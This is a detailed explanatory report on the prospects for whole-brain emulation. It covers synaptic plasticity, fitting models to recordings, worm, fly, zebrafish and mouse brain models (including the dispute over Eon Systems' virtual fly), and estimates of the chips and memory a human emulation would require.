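Neuromodulators and neuropeptides (small protein-like signalling molecules) can travel beyond the synapse and act on cells that aren't connected to the one that released them. The worm C. elegans has about 300 neurons, and its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicted, which the team traced to signalling outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the worm relies unusually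 heavily on signals other than the ordinary neuronal ones, so the mismatch could be smaller in mammals. This will be difficult to check because sensors exist for only 12 to 15 of the hundreds of chemicals involved.

Glia do appear in the images, but most models leave them out, and nobody knows how much accuracy this costs.

### From milliseconds to days

Most of the success in modelling neurons has been with fast processes. The slower ones involve more of the cell's chemistry and are harder to observe.

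| Timescale | What happens | How modellers treat it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages change and neurons spike | Integrate-and-fire or Hodgkin-Huxley equations | Parameters unknown for most cells |
| Milliseconds to seconds | Synapses weaken or strengthen with recent use | A store of transmitter that runs down and refills | Needs recordings from connected cells |
| Seconds to hours | Neuropeptides and neuromodulators alter how cells respond | Usually left out | Few sensors |
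| Hours to days | Synapses change strength in lasting ways | Rules based on the timing of spikes | Simple rules miss known effects |
| Days and longer | Synapses form and disappear | Rarely included | Molecular causes only partly understood |

The best-known rule for lasting change is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If $\Delta t$ is the time from the sending cell's spike to the receiving cell's, the strength of the synapse changes by

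$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \text{if } \Delta t>0,\\ -A_-e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \text{if } \Delta t<0.\end{cases}$$

A synapse becomes stronger when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weaker when the order is reversed. If the maximum strengthening, $A_+$, is 1 percent and the time constant of its decay, $\tau_+$, is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds strengthens the synapse by about 0.6 percent. This simple rule doesn't capture the effects of bursts or firing rate. Modellers have improved it by considering several spikes at once, or by simulating the calcium that enters the cell and triggers the change. They also need some stabilising mechanism, because rules that strengthen synapses between active cells can otherwise make those cells more and more active without limit.

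Many models avoid the problem by keeping every lasting synaptic strength fixed. A frozen-weight model can respond to a stimulus, and it may include the short-lived changes in the second row of the table, but it cannot learn. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) presents such a model for the fly larva. Zanichelli and colleagues base their hardware estimates on two reference models without long-term plasticity, and note that neither could form new memories. A frozen emulation of a person might still have old memories, if synaptic strengths hold them. It might also follow a short conversation for as long as its ongoing activity kept track of it, but it would be unable to remember the conversation the next day.

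Plasticity rules are hard to measure because researchers need to see the same synapses before and after they change, along with the activity in between. Electron and expansion microscopy require dead tissue, so they show each synapse at only one moment. Electrical recordings from single cells keep the tissue alive but usually last minutes or hours, while some changes take days.

In *Ex vivo cortical circuits learn to predict and spontaneously replay temporal patterns*, researchers trained slices of living cortex with red light followed by blue, with different neurons responding to each colour. Afterwards the "red" neurons became active before the "blue" ones even without a stimulus, so the tissue had learned the order. The researchers could measure this order by recording from pairs of cells, but the synaptic changes behind it remain unknown. Even a full explanation would apply to a slice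 cut off from the rest of the brain, without its usual hormones, sleep or sensory input.

If cells of the same type follow the same rules in everyone, neuroscientists would have to discover those rules only once. They could then apply them to each person's wiring, adjusting for genetic differences.

### Fitting the numbers to recordings

Researchers can also work backwards from a brain's activity to its parameters. They record a set of neurons, run the model with a trial set of parameters $p$, and measure the mismatch, for example as

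$$L(p)=\sum_i\sum_t\big(y_i(t)-\hat y_i(t;p)\big)^2,$$

where $y_i(t)$ is the recorded activity of neuron $i$ at time $t$ and $\hat y_i$ is the model's. They then adjust $p$ to make $L$ smaller. Modellers used to do this by hand. Druckmann and colleagues automated it in 2007 with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many candidate models and varies them. Newer simulators can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the mismatch, and improve all the parameters together, much as engineers train artificial neural networks.

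The recordings limit how well the method works. *Distributing task-related neural activity across a cortical network through task-independent connections* used recordings of 1,824 excitatory and 306 inhibitory neurons in mice that were choosing which way to lick. The researchers trained some of the neurons in a spiking network to reproduce the recorded firing rates, and found that the trained activity spread to neurons they had not trained. A match of this kind is weak evidence that the model's connections resemble those of the mouse.

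Schons puts the best optical recordings at about one million cells, each sampled about 20 times a second, or 20 million samples a second. Sampling all 86 billion neurons of a human brain 200 times a second would take 17.2 trillion samples a second, which is 860,000 times as many. In the 1980s, electrodes could record perhaps five cells 200 times a second, so capacity has grown about 20,000-fold in four decades. The gap may be wider, because Zanichelli and colleagues give only 1 to 5 samples a second for typical two-photon microscopes that image several layers of tissue. If a million cells were sampled at that rate, the whole brain would require 3 million to 17 million times as many samples a second.

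The quality of each sample is also limited. These recordings use proteins that glow when calcium enters an active neuron, and one widely used version takes about 150 milliseconds to lose half its brightness after a one-millisecond spike. Proteins that respond directly to voltage are faster but much dimmer, so they need strong light, which damages the cells and usually restricts a session to minutes. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but only for the few thousand cells nearest to them.

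No experiment has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. The closest have reached about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm. Recording on this scale would be much harder in people because the optical methods require genetically altered neurons and an opening in the skull. Functional MRI avoids surgery, but each cubic millimetre of a scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons, and the blood-flow signal it measures takes about ten seconds to rise and fall.

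### Many models for one map

Recording more activity would not necessarily determine the parameters, because different circuits can produce the same activity. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a circuit that controls a crustacean's stomach. Versions with widely different synapses and channels produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

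*Large Deviations Approach to Random Recurrent Neuronal Networks* (2020) contains a case simple enough to write down. Its network has two populations of randomly connected neurons, and $g_{\alpha\beta}$ measures how strongly population $\beta$ affects population $\alpha$. When both populations show the same statistical pattern of activity, the recordings determine only the sum

$$g_{\alpha1}^2+g_{\alpha2}^2.$$

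If the squares of the two strengths add up to 3, the data fit strengths of 1 and $\sqrt2$, but also $\sqrt2$ and 1, or $\sqrt3$ and 0. In the last case, one population receives no input from the other.

A connectome would rule out some of these solutions, but many could remain. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar compared simulated networks that had the same connections but different cell and synapse properties, and found that the shared wiring often left many patterns of activity possible. Recordings from a small subset of the neurons could remove the ambiguity, and *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites this result as a reason to combine connectomes with recordings.

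This is good news for brain emulation because modellers may not have to record every cell. However, it does not establish how many cells they would have to record in a human brain. The simulated networks followed known equations, whereas modellers of a real brain would also be unsure which equations to use. Even a small percentage of the brain's neurons could be too many to record. One percent is 860 million neurons, hundreds of times the number in the largest recording from any animal.

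Knowing what a circuit does can replace some recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues fitted the unknown parameters of a mapped circuit to a visual task. They reported that the approach is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains. Neuroscientist Ila Fiete considers such results promising, but told the McGovern Institute that they will be difficult to extend to the whole brain because nobody knows exactly what most of its circuits do.

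Experimenters can also disturb a circuit to distinguish between explanations that fit its normal activity equally well. In optogenetics, they give neurons genes for light-sensitive channels so that light can switch chosen cells on or off. *Stimulation-mediated reverse engineering of silent neural networks* tested stimulation on simulated integrate-and-fire circuits whose true synaptic strengths were known. Stimulation made the estimates of those strengths more accurate, most clearly for weak connections and medium-strength excitatory ones. Stimulating cells throughout a human brain would require the same access to living neurons that recording does.

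Zanichelli and colleagues propose studying small animals to learn how structure relates to function in large brains. Researchers would collect data on the wiring, molecules and activity of the same animals, then train a model to predict how a cell behaves from its structure and molecules. They could then apply the model to a scanned human brain without recording the activity of most of its cells. The link between synapse size and strength is an early success for this approach, but Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

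### How much detail is enough

The number of missing parameters matters less if the brain tolerates errors in them, and there is good evidence that it tolerates a great deal of error. People can lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still talk and reason. The brain works even though neurons are noisy and synapses often fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives. As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both can crawl and feed.

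Very small chemical changes can have large effects. A tenth of a milligram of LSD alters perception for hours, mainly by acting on one type of serotonin receptor. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can prevent people from forming new memories while they can still hold a conversation. Neither drug needs to change the wiring diagram to have these effects. A model with slightly wrong receptors might run smoothly and still have a different mood or memory from the person it was meant to copy.

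These observations are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs, and the model gets each one wrong by a typical 20 percent in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, leaving the total wrong by about $20/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.2 percent, which would hardly affect the example neuron described earlier. But if every input is 20 percent too weak, the total is also 20 percent too low, and the neuron stops firing. Noise resembles the first case, whereas a drug resembles the second. Many mistakes in an emulation would also resemble the second, because modellers would apply the same wrong value to every cell or receptor of a type.

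Errors in plasticity rules are more worrying because they can accumulate. If a rule made a set of synapses 1 percent too strong each day and nothing corrected it, they would be about 38 times too strong after a year. Living brains have ways of keeping their activity within bounds, and an emulation would need them too. An hour of convincing behaviour would therefore be weak evidence that a model would remain stable, or remain the same person, for years.

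People also disagree about how much of the body an emulation would need to include. Hormones and other chemicals from the body influence mood and drives, so some argue that a faithful emulation would have to reproduce the original body's chemistry. Others reply that people lose limbs and organs, and go through large changes of mood, without losing their memories or identity. They think a simpler body would be enough if it provided adequate sensation and movement.

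Almost nobody expects brain emulation to require simulating every atom. Atomic simulations usually cover less than a few millionths of a second, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open, so these simulations are more useful for working out the constants in simpler equations. Opinions differ widely on how much detail is needed above that level. Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for brain mapping at the McGovern Institute, says that some researchers consider recordings of activity sufficient, others insist on biophysical accuracy, and there is no consensus on what would be good enough.

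Experiments can begin to show which biological details a faithful model needs. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compared a standard artificial network with one that had spiking neurons and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells. Some of these features improved predictions of how a circuit responded when experimenters disturbed it, both in simulated data and in recordings from mice. Zanichelli and colleagues want to study this systematically in small animals, where researchers could measure nearly everything and find out which details a model can omit.

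## What models of worm, fly, fish and mouse brains have shown

Researchers have built brain models of several small animals, and the worm and fly models include nearly every neuron. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported estimates that full emulations of the larval zebrafish and fruit fly brains could be three to eight years away. Whether these estimates are believable depends on what current models get right and how anyone would recognise a successful emulation.

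### The worm

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986. OpenWorm, a community project that began around 2011, set out to use it to simulate a working animal by connecting a simulated nervous system to a simulated body. Laboratories had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers used many values from other species. In the version published in 2018, signals ran from the nerves to the muscles but not back, so the simulated worm could crawl but not sense its surroundings. Finding food by smell and learning from experience remained future goals.

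BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closes this loop. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in fine compartments with 14 types of ion channel. These neurons drive a simulated soft body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. Removing the model's synapses or gap junctions disordered its neural activity and impaired its forward movement, so the connections contribute to the behaviour.

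The model matches real neural activity less closely. Zhao and colleagues calculated how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rose and fell together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and compared the results with recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues give the mean squared error as 0.076, a typical error of about 0.28. Zhao's team had also tuned the synapses to reproduce recorded activity, so this figure mostly measures how well the model fits data it was built to fit. Zhao's team checked only five of the neurons against electrical recordings.

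Simeon and colleagues (2024) tested prediction more directly by training artificial neural networks on the first half of recordings from 284 worms and having them predict the second half. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds at most. The team used the rate at which errors shrank with more data to estimate that predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

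Recordings of neural activity in moving worms still cover only about half of the worm's neurons. Atanas and colleagues (2023) recorded about 150 cells in the heads of some 60 moving worms, for 16 minutes each. The other neurons lie along the body, which bends constantly, so software has to track every cell as the tissue deforms. Researchers can now identify almost all the neurons with fluorescent labels, but damage from the imaging light limits how long each recording can last, and the voltage changes in many worm neurons are too small for today's sensors to detect well.

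### The fly

The best evidence that a wiring diagram can predict function comes from the fruit fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built an integrate-and-fire model of 127,400 neurons, about 91 percent of the adult brain. They set the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ to

$$w_{ij} = W_{\text{syn}}\,\sigma_j\,n_{ij},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses between them on the map, and $\sigma_j$ is +1 if neuron $j$ excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. Software had inferred each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images. The cells' other constants came from earlier studies, which left a single number to fit, $W_{\text{syn}}$. The team chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9, which extends the fly's mouthparts, fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

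They then activated other sensory neurons in the model and noted which cells responded and which cells the response depended on. To check these predictions, they imaged neural activity in real flies, silenced some neurons genetically and switched others on with light. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct. One of the correct predictions, that a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e inhibits feeding, was new to biologists.

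This result is impressive for a model with one fitted number, but it concerns two well-studied behaviours, feeding and grooming. The model has no gap junctions and no learning, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory signals. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. Inhibiting a silent cell changes nothing, so the model can show the effect of inhibition only in cells that other neurons are already exciting.

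Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) had to find many more constants for their model of the fly visual system, described earlier. It contained about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 repeating columns, and all cells of a type had the same properties. The team trained it to estimate the direction and speed of movement at each point in clips from an animated film, without using any recordings of neurons. The model's T4 and T5 cells still came to respond to particular directions of motion, and other cells to brightening or darkening, as their counterparts do in real flies. The model performed much worse when the team gave it incorrect wiring or swapped excitation and inhibition. It describes a typical fly, because the team extended a small mapped region across the whole visual field.

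### The larval zebrafish

A young zebrafish is transparent, so researchers can record most of its brain at once, and the main test of fish models has been whether they can predict those recordings. ZAPBench uses about two hours of activity from the fish that the Harvard, Janelia and Google Research team later imaged for its connectome. The fish's head was fixed while it responded to moving stripes, flashes and other displays in nine tasks, and the microscope sampled each recorded neuron about once a second. A model receives a stretch of the recording and has to predict what comes next. Its score is the mean absolute error,

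$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|y_i(t+h)-\hat y_i(t+h)\right|,$$

averaged over $N$ neurons and $H$ future time steps, where $y_i$ is the recorded brightness of neuron $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the prediction. Lower scores are better, but a model can also keep its error low by predicting that quiet neurons will stay quiet.

Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the raw video instead of on separate traces for each neuron. It beat the trace-based models when both received only a short stretch of preceding activity, and did about as well when they received a long one. On a ninth task, which was left out of its training, it predicted one step ahead better than it predicted further ahead. Training it first on two other fish did not help. The network had no information about the fish's wiring or what the fish was seeing, so its results are weak evidence of how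 well a connectome-based model would do. The video also captured only one sample a second, which is slow for neurons that can fire 40 or 50 times a second.

Two other fish models cover less of the brain but explain more. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in a part of the brainstem that holds the eyes steady, and used their 75,000 synapses to build a simple model. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Liu and colleagues (2024) connected a simplified visual circuit to a simulated body and then to a swimming robot, which could hold its position in moving water by sight alone. The circuit was based on neural recordings, and each of its units represents a whole population of neurons, so the robot shows that one reflex is understood.

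### The mouse

No complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain exists, so modellers must estimate most of the connections. The Blue Brain Project did this for the rat, placing digital neurons in a block of cortex and connecting them where their branches came close together. Its most recent large model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, and it reproduced the results of several laboratory experiments. Critics such as the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac object that the wiring is realistic only in a statistical sense. Very different parameters can also produce similar activity, as the stomach circuit in the previous section showed.

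Billeh and colleagues (2020), at the Allen Institute, modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They adjusted the connections until the cells responded to moving stripes at realistic rates. Independent experiments later confirmed some of the model's predictions about how the cortex is wired. But fitting a model to one kind of measurement does not guarantee that it will match others. Rimehaug and colleagues (2023) found that the model did not reproduce the pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex, and they had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

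In 2025 a Japanese and American team used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with about nine million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. The team had to estimate most of this wiring too. The simulation showed that a supercomputer can run this many detailed neurons, but it could not show that they behave like those of any particular mouse.

The most accurate predictions for the mouse come from a model with no biological wiring, which in this report's terms is a simulation rather than an emulation. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a deep network on 900 minutes of recordings from visual cortex, along with the films the mice were watching and their eye and body movements. They used data from eight mice to train a shared core, which they could then adapt to a new mouse. The network predicted how neurons would respond to films that were not in its training data.

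### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup that wants to emulate brains, released a video of a virtual fly walking through sand, grooming and eating banana, beside flickering dots that represented its neurons. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Chief executive Michael Andregg said the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

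Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the system, which combines existing models and on which Shiu also worked. It repeats four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world activates chosen sensory neurons. Sugar activates taste neurons on the legs or mouthparts, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. Shiu's brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the activity spreads through its connections.
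3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons that the team picked by hand. Most are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 sets forward speed and aDN1 starts grooming, while MN9 starts feeding.
4. Controllers in the virtual body turn these commands into joint movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

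The body is NeuroMechFly v2, which the Swiss institute EPFL developed and describes in *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate*. Its walking controllers had already learned to imitate real flies, so the brain model doesn't have to coordinate six legs. The brain model's output is closer to "forward" or "left", and Eon's team set by hand how much a given firing rate changes the turning speed. The interface's 15-millisecond steps are also coarse, since a neuron firing 100 times a second produces only one or two spikes in each. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, which work in groups, and a nerve cord that the demonstration leaves out.

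The visual activity in the video comes from Lappalainen and colleagues' model. Eon Systems calls this activity "somewhat decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

A short script could produce a very similar video by making the fly groom when there is dust on its antennae, feed when its mouthparts touch sugar, and otherwise walk towards the stronger taste. The body's controllers would turn these commands into movements. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that even a random signal, or a model of another animal's brain, could produce fly-like behaviour, because the controllers turn badly timed commands into normal steps. Earlier virtual flies support this argument. NeuroMechFly v2 followed scent trails around obstacles without a whole-brain model. The virtual fly in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*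 walks and flies under the control of an artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies.

Outsiders could not easily test the argument on Eon's own system. When The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a hobbyist's attempt to rebuild part of the system. The hobbyist hoped that the taste of sugar was making the fly walk, but found that the movement came from directly stimulating a neuron called P9. Attempts to make the fly groom failed. An amateur reconstruction is weak evidence about the original, but it shows how easily a viewer can credit the brain model with a decision that a person made for it.

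The brain activity behind the video could still be meaningful. Shiu and colleagues had tested the feeding and grooming pathways in living flies, and those experiments remain good evidence. The video adds little to them because it shows only behaviour that a script could also produce. Researchers could distinguish the model from a script, which has no neurons to silence, by silencing the same neuron in the model and in a real fly and comparing the results.

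Andregg told The Verge, in reply to critics, that uploading comes in different levels. Critics answered that Shiu's model would then have been a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, as would any model that uses anatomical wiring, so the word would no longer distinguish an upload from a model. The critics have the better case. Emulation can reasonably come in degrees, but uploading is a claim about a particular individual. Eon Systems acknowledges that its fly largely lacks learning, plasticity, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger, and it reported no test of whether the simulation resembled the fly whose brain supplied the map more than any other fly.

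The argument resumed in September 2026, when a new connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons, prompted many amateur projects. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that some played Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said it had trained on one song and could not play others.

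In October, the preprint *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) described a more serious attempt, a spiking model of 172,433 neurons from a female fly that included the nerve cord missing from Eon's version. The researchers kept every parameter at the value in Shiu's model and ran the network in a simulated body without training it. They also let dopamine weaken certain synapses in the mushroom body, the insect's learning centre, while the simulated fly foraged near an odour. Afterwards the fly turned away from that odour. The model's behaviour depends much more on the wiring than that of Eon's version did, though other groups have yet to confirm the result.

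### Does the exact wiring matter?

If a model with scrambled connections does as well as one with the real connections, we can learn little about the connectome from the real one's success. Several studies in 2026 made this comparison, and the results depended heavily on the scrambling method and on what was measured.

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) trained a network with the fly brain's wiring to move a virtual body. Sensory, central and motor neurons developed clearly different activity, whereas in a random network with the same number of neurons and connections they behaved much alike. This is a weak test, because a completely random network lacks even basic features of a brain, such as some neurons having far more partners than others. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* used stricter controls in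 the fly larva. It found that the number and strength of each neuron's connections largely determined the overall response, while the exact wiring determined how inputs travelled through the brain and shaped activity in the mushroom body.

*Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) found that two common ways of scrambling a connectome are flawed because they send more than 10 percent of the smell neurons' output straight to motor commands, compared with 0.012 percent in the real fly. Park let simulated foragers evolve for 600 generations with either a compressed version of the fly connectome or scrambled wiring, and detected no difference in average fitness over the run. When the controls scrambled only the interior and kept the real input and output connections, the average difference was also close to zero. Foraging is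 a simple task, and evolution could adjust the networks to suit it, so the exact interior wiring may matter more for other behaviour. But the experiment shows that success at a task is poor evidence that a model accurately reproduces a brain.

The fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons that tracks which way the animal is facing, is a harder case. In a pilot for *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), networks with heavily scrambled wiring could hold a heading over 40 time steps as well as networks with the real wiring, once both had been trained. When the researchers raised or lowered every connection strength in the trained networks by 1 percent, the median error rose from 3.0 to 21.1 degrees in the worse of the two directions, because errors shared by all the connections do not cancel out. A living fly is unlikely to keep its synapses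 constant to within 1 percent, so its compass probably has some way to correct itself that these models lack.

### What would count as success

Zanichelli and colleagues want models tested on how they behave in a body and respond to controlled disturbances, as well as on how well they predict activity. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that a model's internal activity must match the animal's, even when the animal is doing nothing in particular, and that an upload must carry one individual's memories. Together these suggest five tests, and existing models have passed only parts of them.

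| Test | Closest result | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity the model has not seen | About 20 seconds in worms; responses to new films in mouse visual cortex | Short periods or one brain region |
| Predicting the effect of a disturbance | About 149 of 164 predictions in Shiu's fly model, some of them tested by silencing or activating neurons | Two well-studied behaviours |
| Behaviour in a body | BAAIWorm's zigzag towards a chemical; the untrained fly model of October 2026 | A few behaviours |
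| Learning | The same fly model's avoidance of an odour | One kind of learning, with a rule its builders supplied |
| Individual differences | None | Not passed |

Testing whether a model predicts the effects of disturbing a brain is the most informative test for the effort, because it can distinguish between models that fit normal activity equally well. Matching an animal's behaviour is the easiest test to pass for the wrong reasons. Cowley and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the courtship of 459 pairs of flies, including males with one of 23 types of visual neuron silenced. The model learned to predict the males' behaviour, but its correlation with the activity of real neurons was only 35 percent.

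The most important test for uploading is whether a model behaves like the individual whose brain was mapped, and flies would be a good place to start. Genetically identical flies differ in their habits, and some prefer to turn left or right for days at a time. Researchers could measure a fly's preference, map its brain and see whether the model turned the same way. They would need to test many flies, since a model that ignored the wiring would be right half the time by chance. They would also need better maps. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* found that two reconstructions can differ about as much as two flies do, so a model's turning preference might come from a tracing error.

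## The computing power a human emulation would need

According to Schons, a gaming computer can run a simple model of every neuron in a fruit fly's brain. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. The computing power needed to emulate a human brain depends mainly on how much biological detail the model must include, which nobody knows yet.

### Counting the operations

A computer runs a brain model in small steps of simulated time. In the most straightforward design, it recalculates every synapse and every neuron at each step. One second of brain activity then requires

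$$f\,(S\,c_S + N\,c_N)$$

operations, where $f$ is the number of steps in a second, $S$ and $N$ are the numbers of synapses and neurons, and $c_S$ and $c_N$ are the operations needed to update one of each. An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

Zanichelli and colleagues consider two cases. The simpler one has integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses that respond to every spike with the same pulse. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, and synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with recent use. The data published with their report put the detailed case at about 8 operations per synapse and 345 per neuron, repeated 10,000 times a second. For 170 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons, this comes to

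$$10^4\,(1.7\times10^{14}\times 8 + 8.6\times10^{10}\times 345) \approx 1.4\times10^{19}$$

operations a second. Synapses account for 98 percent of the total, so simplifying the neurons would save very little. Long-term plasticity, neuromodulators and glia would all add to the figure.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, published by the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, covers a much wider range. AI Impacts (2015), a project that studies AI forecasts, lists the three levels of detail that participants in the roadmap's workshop thought most plausible:

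| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Operations a second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10¹⁵ synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes |
| Electrical behaviour | 10¹⁵ compartments, each with about ten variables | 10²² | 10 petabytes |
| Cell chemistry | 10¹⁶ compartments, each with about a hundred chemicals | 10²⁵ | 1,000 petabytes |

The first figure for operations seems to be a mistake. The roadmap assumes 1,000 steps a second and 10 operations per synapse, which gives 10¹⁹ operations a second, close to the detailed case above. The second level needs far more computing power mostly because it divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments instead of five. If five are enough, as Zanichelli and colleagues think they may be in many situations, a human emulation is within reach of today's largest computers. No existing computer is close to powerful enough if each neuron needs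 thousands of compartments or if the chemistry matters.

### From operations to chips

The H100, a processor that Nvidia makes for AI, can perform about 67 trillion general-purpose operations a second, so 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second would require about 200,000 chips. The H100 also has circuits called tensor cores, which are about 15 times as fast but are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. At that speed, 14,000 chips would be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues use the faster rate when they conclude that the emulation could run on Colossus, a cluster that the AI company xAI first built with 100,000 H100s. But a brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so tensor cores would probably help little. At the general-purpose rate, the original Colossus had only about half the chips required.

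Even 200,000 chips would be far too few for the straightforward design, because they could not read data from memory fast enough. If each synapse needs 16 bytes, all the synapses together take up 2.7 petabytes. Reading them all 10,000 times a second means moving 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so the design would need nine million chips, most of which would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

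Engineers call this problem the memory wall, and it has been getting worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates would multiply processing speed by 59,000, memory speed by 110 and connection speed by 29.

Eugene Izhikevich ran into a related limit in 2005, when he simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors. He couldn't store that many synapses, so his program regenerated them from a formula whenever it needed them. Simulating one second took 50 days. An emulation couldn't use this method, because no formula would regenerate the connections in a particular person's brain.

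### Skipping the idle synapses

The straightforward design wastes most of its computation, because it updates each synapse 10,000 times a second while neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how the synapse has changed since the previous spike.

Such an update might take 100 operations. If every neuron fires once a second on average, the synapses need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second instead of 1.36 × 10¹⁹. The neurons still need regular updates because their voltages change continuously, and these take 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The total falls about 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10¹⁷, which fewer than 5,000 H100s could supply. In the detailed case, the neuron updates alone limit the reduction to a factor of about 47, so Zanichelli and colleagues' own figures for a human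 brain don't support their description of it as several orders of magnitude.

The chips would still have to hold every synapse in memory, active or not. According to an informal analysis posted online in 2026, which relied on an AI model for much of its arithmetic, memory would determine how many chips are needed, between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s. Each chip has 80 gigabytes, so 40,000 of them provide about 19 bytes per synapse. That is enough for the 16 bytes above and, if the model stores some numbers less precisely, for a few more that record long-term changes. With 10,000 chips, each synapse would get fewer than 5 bytes, which would be enough only if modellers could delete most of the weaker synapses without harm, and nobody has shown that they can.

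The analysis also assumes, too optimistically, that memory speed would no longer be a constraint. By its own figures, each spike arriving at a synapse moves 64 bytes, and chips reach only 10 to 30 percent of their top memory speed when the data are scattered. Reading and writing would require 12,000 to 36,000 chips at one spike a second per neuron, and three times as many at three spikes a second. An estimate of 20,000 chips is a reasonable basis for further calculation, but the true number could easily be several times higher.

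Neuromorphic chips, which work in this event-driven way, are another option. Hala Point, a system that Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, holds 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems could hold as many neurons as a human brain, but holding as many synapses would take more than 1,300.

### The largest run so far

A simulation at Fudan University in Shanghai has come closest to running a model on this scale. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, used 14,012 graphics processors with 16 gigabytes of memory each to run 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. One second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. Schons reports that the team simulated about five minutes of brain time. At the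 slower speed, that would take about ten hours.

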